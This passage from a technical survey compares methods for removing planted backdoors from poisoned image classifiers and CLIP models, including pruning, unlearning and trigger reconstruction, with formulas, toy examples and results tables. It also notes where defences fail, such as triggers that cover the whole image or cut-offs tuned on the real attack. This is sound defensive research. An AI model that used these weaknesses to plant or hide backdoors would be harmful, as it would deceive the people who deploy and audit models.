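For BadNets, the difference in clean accuracy between TBAR with the real trigger and CleanCLIP was five points on SUN397, which was smaller than on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 it was about twice the ImageNet difference. The poisoned model classified 63.8% of CIFAR-100 images correctly before removal, 63.9% after TBAR and 48.4% after CleanCLIP. Part of this gap is due to a harsh CleanCLIP run, which took about three times as many training steps as the runs by Singh and colleagues, though at half the learning rate. It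 lowered ImageNet accuracy by ten points, while theirs lowered it by about four on a ResNet-50.

These backdoors may also be unusually easy to subtract. Abdelraheem and colleagues planted them by briefly fine-tuning a clean CLIP at a low learning rate, and computed the task vector with the same settings. A backdoor learned throughout pretraining might not lie along a single direction in weight space, and they don't test that case.

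Estimating the trigger can fail. DECREE does not detect BadCLIP, so TBAR has no estimated trigger to use against it. With the real trigger, TBAR cut BadCLIP's ASR on the larger ViT-L/14 from nearly 100% to 0.1%. For an attack that adds a wave pattern to the whole image, both the poisoned model and the original CLIP labelled images containing the estimated trigger as "television". Abdelraheem and colleagues found the true target, "banana", only by comparing the two models' scores. This comparison requires the original, clean model, and a defender who has that model can often use it instead of the poisoned one.

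### What each method must know

FST, FT-SAM and D3 need labelled images of the classes the model was trained on, typically 2% to 5% of the original training set, but no information about the trigger or the target. They also rely on the assumption that the backdoor depends on weights that clean training or a push away from the old classifier will change.

The strongest form of TBAR needs the trigger, the target and 1,500 to 2,000 triggered examples. A defender who has caught an attack in use might have these, but could then also fine-tune on the triggered images with corrected captions, which targets the backdoor directly. Abdelraheem and colleagues compare TBAR with gradient ascent and with fine-tuning on clean data, but not with this simpler method, so it is unclear how much subtraction adds when the trigger is known.

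With an estimated trigger, TBAR requires no prior knowledge of the attack, but its success depends on how closely the estimate matches the real trigger, which the defender can't check. On ViT-L/14, using estimated triggers reduced the real triggers' success rate to 1.2% for Blended but only to 15.3% for BadNets, the simplest attack.

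## Perturbing neurons to find and disable those that carry the backdoor

FST, FT-SAM and D3 change many weights without identifying which ones carry the backdoor. Pruning methods try to find the responsible neurons and disable only those. Gu and colleagues could identify these neurons in their traffic-sign network because they had the trigger. Most methods in this section work without the trigger, by disturbing the network and observing which neurons react. In a convolutional network, a neuron here means a filter, a set of weights that responds to one pattern anywhere in the image.

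### Fine-Pruning

Fine-Pruning (2018), the earliest of these methods, selects neurons by their activity on clean images rather than by perturbing them. It ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer and removes the least active first. Pruning stops when accuracy on clean validation images clearly drops, and fine-tuning then restores some of the lost accuracy.

Fine-Pruning works if triggers and ordinary images activate different neurons. If a neuron responds to both, it is active on clean images, so Fine-Pruning keeps it. Neurons for rare but useful features are inactive on most images, so they are pruned early, and accuracy may drop before pruning reaches the backdoor. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) tested Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images and 12 attacks. The average attack success rate was still 56%, and it was 98%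 for FC, which optimises its triggered images so that their features collide with those of clean images.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for a sign of the backdoor that doesn't depend on a neuron being inactive. They multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to one, chosen by gradient ascent to raise the loss on clean images. Poisoned networks made more errors than a clean network under perturbations of the same size. In most of those errors, the poisoned networks predicted the backdoor's target label, although none of the images had the trigger.

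Their explanation is that a backdoor neuron is close to silent on clean images, but a modest change to its weights and bias can activate it. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) therefore learns a mask *m*, with one number between 0 and 1 for each neuron, that keeps the clean loss low even under the worst perturbation:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

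Here *w* and *b* are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's mask value. The perturbations *δ* and *ξ* can change weights and biases by at most a fraction *ε*, which is 0.4 by default. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean data, multiplied by *α*, which is 0.2. All mask values start at 1. After training, ANP sets the weights of every neuron with a mask value below 0.2 to zero and returns all the others to full strength. A few hundred images are enough to learn the mask because it has only one value per neuron, and a ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights.

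A network with three neurons illustrates the steps. It gives "banana" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where the score *s* is the sum of the neurons' contributions in the table. The input is a clean photograph of an apple. Neuron 1 responds to apple skin, neuron 2 to stalks, which are rarely visible, and neuron 3 to the trigger.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted input | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
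| Bias | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Output | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Effect of each unit of output on *s* | −1 | −5 | +3 |
| Contribution to *s* | −5 | −1 | +1.5 |
| Contribution under the worst perturbation | −3 | −0.6 | +12.9 |
| Mask after training | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

The score is −4.5, so the network gives "banana" a probability of 1.1%. The trigger raises neuron 3's weighted input from 5 to 8 and the probability to 98.9%. Fine-Pruning would remove neuron 2 first, because it has the lowest output.

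ANP's worst perturbation weakens neurons 1 and 2 by 40%. For neuron 3, it raises the weighted input to 7 and shrinks the bias to −2.7, so the output rises from 0.5 to 4.3. This brings the score to 9.3, and the network classifies a clean apple as a banana. Lowering the mask of neuron 3 reduces the resulting loss, while lowering either of the other masks would increase it. Neuron 3's perturbed output is 5(*m*₃ + 0.4) − 2.7, which reaches zero at *m*₃ = 0.14. Training stops there, with the full objective down from 7.44 to 0.02. Since 0.14 is below the cut-off of 0.2, ANP prunes neuron 3, and the triggered apple's probability of "banana" falls to 0.2%.

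ANP can find a neuron that is nearly inactive on clean images, but only if those images contribute something to its input. In the example, the gradient for neuron 3's mask is proportional to the neuron's weighted input. If clean images contributed nothing to that input, the gradient would be zero, the mask would stay at 1 and the backdoor would survive.

With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, Wu and Wang lowered the average ASR of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% without fine-tuning. The perturbation was essential, because when they learned the masks from the clean loss alone, none came close to zero and the ASR stayed high. But a strong enough perturbation makes ordinary neurons look sensitive too, so increasing it can make the defense worse. Against Blended, one gradient step with *ε* = 0.4 led ANP to prune 233 neurons and left an ASR of 0.5%, while ten steps led it to prune 296 and left 31.3%.

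### Reconstructive neuron pruning

ANP did much worse when the backdoor shared features with clean images. Li and colleagues found that the FC attack still succeeded 74.8% of the time after ANP. Their own method, reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), damages the network more thoroughly and tracks how it recovers.

First, RNP trains the network to get clean images wrong. It maximises the clean loss, adjusting every weight, until accuracy is no better than guessing. This is called clean unlearning. RNP then freezes the damaged weights *θ̂* and restores as much accuracy as possible by adjusting only one mask value per filter:

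$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\;\mathcal{L}(m\odot\hat\theta)$$

Finally, it goes back to the original poisoned network, prunes the filters whose masks ended low and discards the damaged weights.

Recovery has to be coarser than unlearning, because if it could adjust individual weights, it would reverse the damage without revealing which neurons carry the backdoor. Li and colleagues say that the coarse mask makes the network reuse its backdoor neurons to replace lost clean features, which drives their mask values towards zero. A simpler explanation fits their observations at least as well. They found that the unlearned network tends to give the target label for every clean image. Mask values start at 1 and can't exceed it, so recovery can only turn filters down, and an obvious way to reduce the loss is to turn down those that push towards the target label.

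Both steps were necessary. Against BadNets, recovery without unlearning left the ASR at 100%, while pruning without recovery removed the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 40.5%. The full method lowered the average ASR of the 12 attacks from 96.3% to 5.0%, while ANP lowered it to 14.3%. The full method also lowered average clean accuracy by 1.4 points. For BadNets, it pruned 41 neurons, while ANP pruned 94. Li and colleagues also tested an attack that hides the neurons RNP would find and then fine-tunes the model. RNP reduced its ASR from 73% to 18%, and ANP reduced it to 54%.

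RNP does badly when few examples carry the trigger. With 250 poisoned images instead of 5,000, it removed the BadNets backdoor, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 56%, and fine-tuning brought it back only to 77%. Li and colleagues think the backdoor neurons are harder to separate from clean ones in this case, which agrees with the FST findings on low poisoning rates. A larger cleaning set can also reduce clean accuracy, which dropped from nearly 90% to below 30% as the set grew to 5,000 images for two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image.

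### Why unlearning clean images should expose a backdoor

Two-stage backdoor defence (TSBD) skips the recovery mask and reads the backdoor directly from the unlearning. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, compared two ways of damaging a poisoned network. One raised the loss on clean images, and the other raised the loss on triggered images with the target label, which removes the backdoor but requires the trigger. For each neuron *k*, they added up the absolute changes in its weights:

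$$\mathrm{NWC}_k=\sum_i\big|\hat\theta_{k,i}-\theta_{k,i}\big|$$

The neurons that changed most in the clean process also tended to change most in the triggered one, so a defender can run the clean process to guess which neurons would change most in the triggered one.

The three-neuron network suggests why this happens even though clean images don't contain the trigger. To misclassify the apple, unlearning can silence neurons 1 and 2, which adds at most 6 to the banana score. It can also strengthen neuron 3, whose contribution has no upper limit. The backdoor already provides a way to produce a wrong answer, so training for wrong answers tends to amplify it. Measurements by Lin and colleagues support this explanation. During clean unlearning, the neurons' responses to triggered images rose, while their responses to clean images changed only slightly.

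Li and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about unlearning without a recovery step. They argue that it mainly damages clean neurons, so one should remove the neurons that changed *least*. The evidence is against this for the networks that Lin and colleagues studied. They ranked neurons by how strongly the real trigger changed their activation, and the neurons whose weights changed most matched that ranking better than those chosen by Fine-Pruning, ANP or RNP.

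In the two-weight banana classifier, however, the weight that changes least carries the backdoor. Clean images have *x*₂ = 0, so unlearning them lowers *w*₁ and leaves the trigger's weight *w*₂ at exactly 10. Ranking by change would pick out *w*₁, the only useful weight, and resetting it and fine-tuning would restore the classifier with its backdoor intact. Large changes therefore identify backdoor neurons only when clean images partly activate the backdoor, and a defender can't easily tell whether they do. The ranking also flags neurons in networks without a backdoor, because some neurons always change more than others.

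### Resetting weights and fine-tuning

TSBD selects the 15% of neurons with the largest changes. Among those neurons' weights, it finds the 70% that changed most and sets them to zero in the original poisoned network. Resetting only some of the weights limits the damage to neurons that are also useful on clean inputs. Against the Blended attack, Lin and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to zero this way with a clean accuracy of 82.7%, compared with 76.1% when they reset whole neurons.

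The second stage is recovery. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the Blended model from 82.7% to 91.4%, but it also raised the ASR from zero to 6.4%. TSBD therefore adds a penalty on the size of the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\rVert_2$$

Lin and colleagues chose the penalty because neurons in poisoned networks had larger gradients during unlearning than neurons in clean networks. To avoid computing second derivatives, they mix the ordinary gradient with one taken at a nearby point where the loss is higher. The second gradient is similar to the one FT-SAM uses. With the penalty, the attack success rate of Blended after fine-tuning was 2.6%, and accuracy was about the same.

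Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, TSBD lowered the average ASR from 97.3% to 2.2% with little apparent loss of accuracy, using 5% of the training data for cleaning. It still worked against BadNets and Blended when Lin and colleagues varied the share of neurons in which it reset weights from 1% to 90%. That is convenient for a defender, but it weakens the case for ranking the neurons. When TSBD resets weights in 90% of them, their ranking hardly matters, and much of the success must come from the large reset and the fine-tuning that follows.

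### Unlearning, then relearning

Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, use the same signal in the final layer alone. Their method, ULRL, has to work with 1% of the training data. It unlearns clean images until accuracy on them falls below 20%, measures how far each final-layer neuron's weights have moved and flags the outliers. It then returns the network to its poisoned weights, gives the flagged neurons new random weights and retrains everything on clean images with the loss

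$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,w)+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\langle w_i,\,w_i^{\text{ori}}\rangle}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_i^{\text{ori}}\rVert}$$

where *S* is the set of flagged neurons. The second term is the cosine between each flagged neuron's new and old weights, so training turns those weights away from their old direction. FST does something similar to the whole classifier.

In one run, the researchers applied ULRL to a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor whose target was class 0. Neurons 0 and 6 scored 23.2 and 12.4, above the outlier cut-off of 3.5, so ULRL reset them, replacing 1,026 parameters in all. The ASR fell from 99.9% to 28.1% after three passes of retraining and to 0.5% after eight, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 90.4%. Each neuron in the final layer stands for one class, so flagging neurons there amounts to guessing the target label. Neuron 0 was the correct guess.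 Neuron 6 looks like a false alarm, but it did little harm because retraining could repair it.

Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, ULRL lowered the average ASR from 98.2% to 1.2%, while average clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points. The average rose because retraining repaired the models from three attacks, which had left them with an accuracy of about 84%. For the other nine attacks, accuracy fell by about one point on average.

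The benefit of resetting only a few neurons is clearer on CIFAR-100, where a 1% cleaning set has about five images per class. FST lost about 22 points of accuracy and ULRL lost about one, excluding one attack that had badly damaged the model it targeted. FST has to relearn the classifier for all 100 classes from those few images, while ULRL relearns it only for the classes it flags.

Newer work tries to protect clean accuracy during the unlearning itself. *UPGP* (2026) perturbs the network by unlearning and then constrains its updates with gradient projection, which Song and colleagues describe as a way to limit interference with the main task. In general, gradient projection removes the part of each update that lies along directions important to a task worth preserving. If the update is (3, 4) and clean accuracy depends on the first coordinate, projection leaves (0, 4). A small step in that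 direction barely changes clean performance. However, if the backdoor depends on the same coordinate, projection also removes the part of the update that would have eliminated the backdoor.

*UPGP* reports that, across six attacks and two network architectures, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell by 96.3 points and robust accuracy rose by 83.7 points, while performance on the main task was maintained. About 13% of triggered images therefore stopped producing the target label but still received a wrong one.

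### Choosing the cut-off

Every pruning method needs a rule for how many neurons to remove. In the three-neuron example, ANP gave neuron 3, the backdoor neuron, a mask of 0.14. A cut-off of 0.2 removes this neuron and the backdoor with it, but a cut-off of 0.1 returns it to full strength, and the trigger works on apples as well as it did before pruning. Li and colleagues saw an equally sharp change when they varied RNP's cut-off on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor.

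| Cut-off | Neurons pruned | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.4% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.8% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.2% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.9% |

Between cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.7 the backdoor disappears, but clean accuracy, the only column a defender sees, changes by just 0.6 points. Li and colleagues suggest pruning until accuracy has fallen by about two points, which works here because it leads to a cut-off of 0.7. Someone who tolerated a loss of one point would stop at 0.65 and deploy a model with an ASR of 81%. Li and colleagues also recommend cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.7, a range they judged partly by ASR, but on this network only the very top of that range works.

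Wu and Wang tuned ANP's settings on BadNets, an attack they had planted themselves, and used the same settings against the other attacks. A defender could copy this method. Cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.5 worked for all four network architectures they tried. But BadNets is among the easiest backdoors to remove, so a cut-off just high enough to remove it may be too low for a harder attack.

Benchmarks sometimes tune defenses using information a defender would not have. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports that BackdoorBench selects ANP's pruning cut-off by its attack success rate (ASR) on the test set, which can only be measured with the real trigger. This makes the published results look better than a defender could expect, because pruning can stop just after the backdoor disappears, when as little accuracy as possible has been lost. A defender who cannot measure the ASR has to prune further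 to be safe and lose more accuracy, or stop earlier and risk leaving the backdoor in place. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that ignores the ASR, ANP reduced clean accuracy more, even on models that had never had a working backdoor.

Results for the same method consequently vary widely between papers. Lin and colleagues and Min, Pham and Sun both tested ANP and RNP on what appear to be the same poisoned networks, since the starting accuracy and ASR agree to two decimal places. Against Blended, ANP left an ASR of 84.9% in the first paper and 5.3% in the second, but clean accuracy was six points lower in the second. RNP left an ASR of 79.7% in the first and zero in the second, with clean accuracies of 88.8% and 70.4%. Lin and colleagues had five times as much clean data, so the cut-off may not explain the whole difference. Still, the two papers' results look like different points on the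 same trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving clean accuracy.

Removing too many neurons does less harm when a method fine-tunes after pruning, because training repairs much of the damage. This is probably why TSBD tolerated such a wide range of settings. ULRL also retrains, but it still needs a value for *α*, the weight on its cosine penalty. On Tiny ImageNet, Min, Pham and Sun used 0.001 for one network architecture and 0.5 for another, so a defender can't assume that one value suits every model.

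## Perturbing inputs and hidden features, then training the model to ignore them

Pruning disables the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. Another approach keeps all the neurons and trains the model to ignore the trigger. Defenders lack triggered images with correct labels to train on, so several methods search for a perturbation that misleads the model much as the trigger does, then train the model to answer correctly when that perturbation is present.

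### Neural Cleanse and the search for a small trigger

Neural Cleanse (2019) is an early method of this kind for image classifiers. For each class *k*, it looks for a mask *m*, which sets how strongly each pixel changes, and a pattern *p*, which sets what it changes to. With *x̃* for the altered image, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_i),\,k\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1,\qquad \tilde x=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$$

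The first term is small when the model assigns every altered image to class *k*. The second adds up the mask values, so it penalises large triggers. It should take a large change to make a clean network classify every photograph as "cat", but a small patch is enough if "cat" is the target of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse compares the masks across classes and treats a class with an unusually small mask as the likely target. It then repairs the network by adding the reconstructed trigger to clean images and fine-tuning on them with their correct labels.

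Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, point out that this approach is slow because it searches separately for every class, and that its outlier test fails when the attacker targets many classes, since small masks are then no longer unusual.

The size penalty causes another problem when the real trigger covers the whole image. Suppose the two-weight banana classifier has a third feature, a small natural pattern that raises the "banana" score with a weight of 8. The trigger has a weight of 10 but is spread over every pixel, so the search returns the small pattern instead. Training on apples with that pattern and the correct label raises *w*₁ from 4 to 8 and lowers the pattern's weight from 8 to 4, so these apples now score −4. The trigger's weight is still 10, so an apple with the real trigger scores 2, and the model still gives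 "banana" a probability of 88%.

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of failure in *CLIP-Inspector* when they adapted Neural Cleanse to CLIP. They tested it on 40 backdoored models and 10 clean ones, with triggers that mostly covered the whole image. It identified the target in only 4 of the 40 backdoored models, and its scores separated backdoored from clean models no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). Neural Cleanse was not designed for image-wide triggers, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't rule them out.

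### I-BAU: one perturbation for every image

Zeng and colleagues drop both the mask and the guess at the target. Their method, I-BAU, searches for a single perturbation *δ* that causes as many errors as possible when added to every clean image, and trains the model to resist it:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\;H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

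Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but finds a different perturbation for each image. I-BAU uses one perturbation for all the images because a backdoor trigger usually works on any image. The defender doesn't know the attacker's target label, so the inner search raises the loss on the correct label instead of lowering it on the target.

The obvious method alternates between finding the worst *δ* for the current model and updating the model against it. When Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times with an existing algorithm for shared perturbations, ASR fell slowly and erratically, and it varied widely between runs. They give two reasons. The algorithm adds up perturbations made for individual images, which can cancel each other out. Alternating also relies on a theorem that holds only if the search for *δ* finds the true maximum, which it rarely does in a neural network.

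I-BAU corrects for the incomplete search. If *δ* depends on the weights *θ*, the gradient of the loss has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta,\theta)+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H(\delta,\theta),\qquad \frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H$$

The first part measures how the loss changes with the weights while the perturbation stays fixed. The second part accounts for how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. At an exact maximum, ∇_δ *H* is zero and the second part vanishes, so simple alternation would work if the search were perfect.

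A one-dimensional example shows how the correction works. Let *H* = *θδ* − *δ*²/2 and *θ* = 2. The worst perturbation is *δ* = 2, where the loss is 2 and its true gradient with respect to *θ* is also 2. Suppose the search stops halfway, at *δ* = 1. The first part of the gradient is then only 1. The second part is the product of ∂*δ*/∂*θ* = 1 and ∇_δ *H* = 2 − 1 = 1, which adds the missing 1. The correction is exact here because *H* is quadratic in *δ*. In a neural network it is approximate, and I-BAU estimates it with a few rounds of an iterative solver instead of inverting a huge matrix.

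Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU still works with 100 clean images and, against single-target attacks, runs more than 13 times as fast as the quickest competing method. Its main assumption is that a single added pattern can stand in for the trigger. No such pattern exactly reproduces WaNet's warp or the separate triggers that Input-Aware generates for each image, so I-BAU can remove these backdoors only if some shared pattern also activates them.

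### SAU: perturbations that fool two models

Every image classifier, poisoned or not, has adversarial weaknesses. A search for harmful perturbations finds these weaknesses along with the backdoor, and training against all of them tends to lower clean accuracy. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU, 2023) narrows the search to adversarial examples that fool both the original poisoned model and the model being repaired.

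SAU requires a perturbation to fool both the poisoned model and the repaired model, because a triggered image always fools the poisoned model and also fools the repaired one for as long as the backdoor survives. Training can ignore a perturbation that fools only the poisoned model, because the repair has already dealt with it, and one that fools only the repaired model, because it exploits a new weakness. But the repaired model starts as a copy of the poisoned one and inherits its ordinary weaknesses, so SAU also trains against some perturbations unrelated to the backdoor. In one comparison, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost four points.

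### Reconstructing the trigger's effect on hidden features

A trigger may be a patch, a warp or a different pattern for each image, but to succeed it has to push the network's last features towards the target class. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, therefore look for that push directly and ignore the pixels. (Some methods for language models also perturb embeddings, since words can't change by small amounts.)

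The trigger-activated change is the difference between a neuron's activation with and without the trigger. The defender can't measure it, so Iwahana and colleagues estimate it for the feature vector *x̂* that enters the final linear layer. They assume that the attacker's trigger causes a small change that is just large enough to produce the target. For each class *k*, they find the shortest vector *s* that moves every clean image into that class:

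$$s_k=\arg\min_{s}\;\tfrac12\lVert s\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^{\top}(\hat x_i+s)\ge 0\;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\neq k$$

where *w*_k and *w*_j are the final layer's weights for the two classes. Suppose there are only two classes and the difference between their weights is (3, 4). Three apples have feature vectors whose products with this difference are −10, −15 and −20. To turn all three into bananas, *s* has to add 20, and the shortest vector that does so is (2.4, 3.2), with a length of 4. The problem is convex, so a solver finds the best answer reliably, whereas a search over pixels can get stuck.

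Poisoning moves the target class's decision boundary closer to clean images, so the target should need the shortest vector. Iwahana and colleagues measure how many standard deviations each vector's length lies from the mean. On CIFAR-10, the target scored between −2.35 and −2.92 for six attacks, and no other class scored below −0.55. The test found the target for all six attacks on all three datasets.

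The test's cut-off was −2 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, where an unpoisoned model had a class at −2.45 that a cut-off of −2 would have flagged. The test also assumes a single target. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and at most one of ten numbers can lie more than two standard deviations below their mean, so the test can never flag two targets on that dataset. Iwahana and colleagues leave models with several targets to later work.

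With *p* for the suspected target, the repair minimises two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W^{\top}(\hat x_i+s_p)+b),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

The first preserves ordinary performance, and the second trains the model to give the correct label even after *s*_p has pushed the features towards the target. Raising *β* lowers both ASR and clean accuracy. Iwahana and colleagues set it to 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 2.0 for GTSRB and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet, partly based on the real ASR.

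The formula also leaves a loophole like the one in PAR's loss. The method computes *s*_p once, before fine-tuning. If training made all the features ten times as large and the final weights a tenth as large, the model's outputs would stay the same on both clean and triggered images. The fixed *s*_p would then have only a tenth of the effect, so the second loss would fall while the backdoor survived. The low ASRs below suggest that training did little of this. Recomputing *s*_p during training would close the loophole.

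The table gives average ASR, then clean accuracy, for six attacks, both in percent. The defender had 5% of the training data.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 99.7 / 93.7 | 99.5 / 92.2 | 99.0 / 94.2 |
| FT-SAM | 2.0 / 92.9 | 6.5 / 90.3 | 34.1 / 94.6 |
| SAU | 1.1 / 90.0 | 2.6 / 88.2 | 0.1 / 92.9 |
| Latent reconstruction | 2.4 / 92.2 | 1.7 / 89.4 | 2.4 / 93.9 |

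Iwahana and colleagues say that their method outperforms existing defences, but the table only partly supports this. On their combined score, FT-SAM did better on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, and SAU did better on GTSRB. Latent reconstruction was more consistent than FT-SAM and kept more accuracy than SAU. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered ASR from 99.8% to 0.4% and accuracy from 62.2% to 58.9%. The other baselines did much worse than in their own papers. FST, for instance, left an average ASR of 39.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 0.5% its developers reported.

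Triggers that vary or cover the whole image were no harder to remove than simple ones. On CIFAR-10, ASR fell to 0.5% for WaNet and 0.4% for Input-Aware, but only to 10.9% for BadNets, the simplest attack. This fits the idea behind the method, since triggers that look different can still shift the last features in a similar direction.

Iwahana and colleagues also tested how much using the correct target class matters by replacing *s*_p with the vector of a randomly chosen class at each training step. On Tiny ImageNet, ASR rose from 0.4% with the correct target to 3.9%, and clean accuracy dropped another five points, from 58.9% to 53.8%. Training with random classes still removed most of the backdoor because the target class was sometimes chosen.

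The estimate was much less useful for pruning. When Iwahana and colleagues used it to choose which neurons to remove, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 46%. Fine-tuning the pruned BadNets model raised its ASR from 38% back to 100%.

### InverTune: from the target to the trigger to the neurons

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so a defender can't run one search per class. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026, solves this by finding the target first. The method has three steps.

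The first step finds one perturbation that makes the poisoned CLIP misclassify as many images as possible, with no particular wrong answer in mind. It then compares how often the model gives each label with and without the perturbation:

$$y_t=\arg\max_{y}\,\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

A backdoor makes it easy for the model to misclassify images as the target, so the perturbation tends to push them towards it. With the BadCLIP attack and the target "mushroom", the share of images labelled "mushroom" rose by 97 percentage points. The signal was weaker for other attacks. With WaNet, "mushroom" rose by 26.4 points and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, by 26.0. The candidate targets still have to come from a list, and Sun and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

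The second step reconstructs a trigger for that target. It uses a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}+\lambda_4\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The alignment loss pulls the embedding of the altered image towards the target's caption and away from other captions. The second loss keeps this embedding close to the original photograph's, the third keeps the two images visually similar, and the last keeps the mask small. For patch attacks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the correct corner of the image. For the Blended and WaNet attacks, the reconstruction looked nothing like the real trigger, but it activated the backdoor on about 90% of images.

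The third step repairs only the neurons that react to the reconstructed trigger. It compares each layer's average activations with and without the trigger and selects the layers that change unusually strongly. In the ResNet-50, this was only the last of the four stages. In the transformer ViT-B/32, it was two blocks near the middle. Within those layers, a clustering algorithm splits the neurons into two groups by how much they changed, and training updates only the more sensitive group, using

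$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}}=\sum_{i\in\text{critical}}\big\lVert a_i^{\text{clean}}-a_i^{\text{triggered}}\big\rVert^2+\beta\,\big\lVert \mathrm{sim}(x,y)-\mathrm{sim}_{\text{orig}}(x,y)\big\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the chosen neurons respond the same way with and without the trigger. The second keeps clean images as similar to their captions as they were before the repair. Without the second term, clean accuracy fell to 0.12%, because neurons that always give the same output satisfy the first term perfectly.

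The first two steps use 50,000 ImageNet images, and the repair takes 200 training iterations on a single batch of 64. The whole process takes about two hours on one consumer graphics card. The table compares the method with PAR on a ResNet-50, again with ImageNet ASR first and clean accuracy second. SIG adds a wave pattern to the whole image, and BadEncoder trains a backdoor directly into the image encoder.

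| Attack | Poisoned | PAR | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.7 / 58.2 | 6.0 / 53.6 | 0.0 / 56.1 |
| Blended | 96.4 / 58.7 | 0.2 / 54.2 | 0.1 / 53.5 |
| SIG | 82.6 / 58.3 | 22.9 / 52.0 | 0.3 / 54.3 |
| WaNet | 96.2 / 58.6 | 4.5 / 53.9 | 0.1 / 54.8 |
| BadEncoder | 80.1 / 53.1 | 2.3 / 54.3 | 1.0 / 55.8 |
| BadCLIP | 98.4 / 58.3 | 17.8 / 51.0 | 0.5 / 55.3 |

InverTune nearly eliminated every backdoor, and it kept more accuracy than PAR for five of the six attacks. It also did well on retrieval, where PAR had sometimes failed badly. The ASR on COCO was at most 1.7%, even when a target caption anywhere in the top ten counted as a success.

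Sun and colleagues' results for PAR need some caution, because they used twice as much data as Singh and colleagues and a sixth of the peak learning rate. With BadCLIP on ViT-B/32, they measured an ASR of 76.4% after PAR, while Singh and colleagues had measured 18.2%. Sun and colleagues also didn't test the stripe, triangle and text triggers on which PAR performed worst. InverTune reduced accuracy more on vision transformers, by six to seven points, so repairing only a few neurons doesn't always preserve accuracy.

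Sun and colleagues also applied the method to a CLIP model without a backdoor. The suspected target changed from run to run, the reconstructed triggers worked on less than 0.2% of images, and the repair lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. In another test, they planted four BadCLIP backdoors with different targets in one model. One round of repair left three of them with an ASR of 21 to 23%. A second round brought all four below 2.5%, and accuracy ended 3.6 points below where it started.

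### How the size penalty affects the search

Like Neural Cleanse, InverTune penalises large masks, but only lightly. Sun and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, *λ*₄, and measured how often the reconstructed trigger produced the target.

| Real trigger | *λ*₄ = 0.01 (default) | *λ*₄ = 0.05 | *λ*₄ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 83.7% | 48.8% | 43.3% |
| Overlay (Blended) | 90.2% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
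| Warp (WaNet) | 90.8% | 30.1% | 20.0% |
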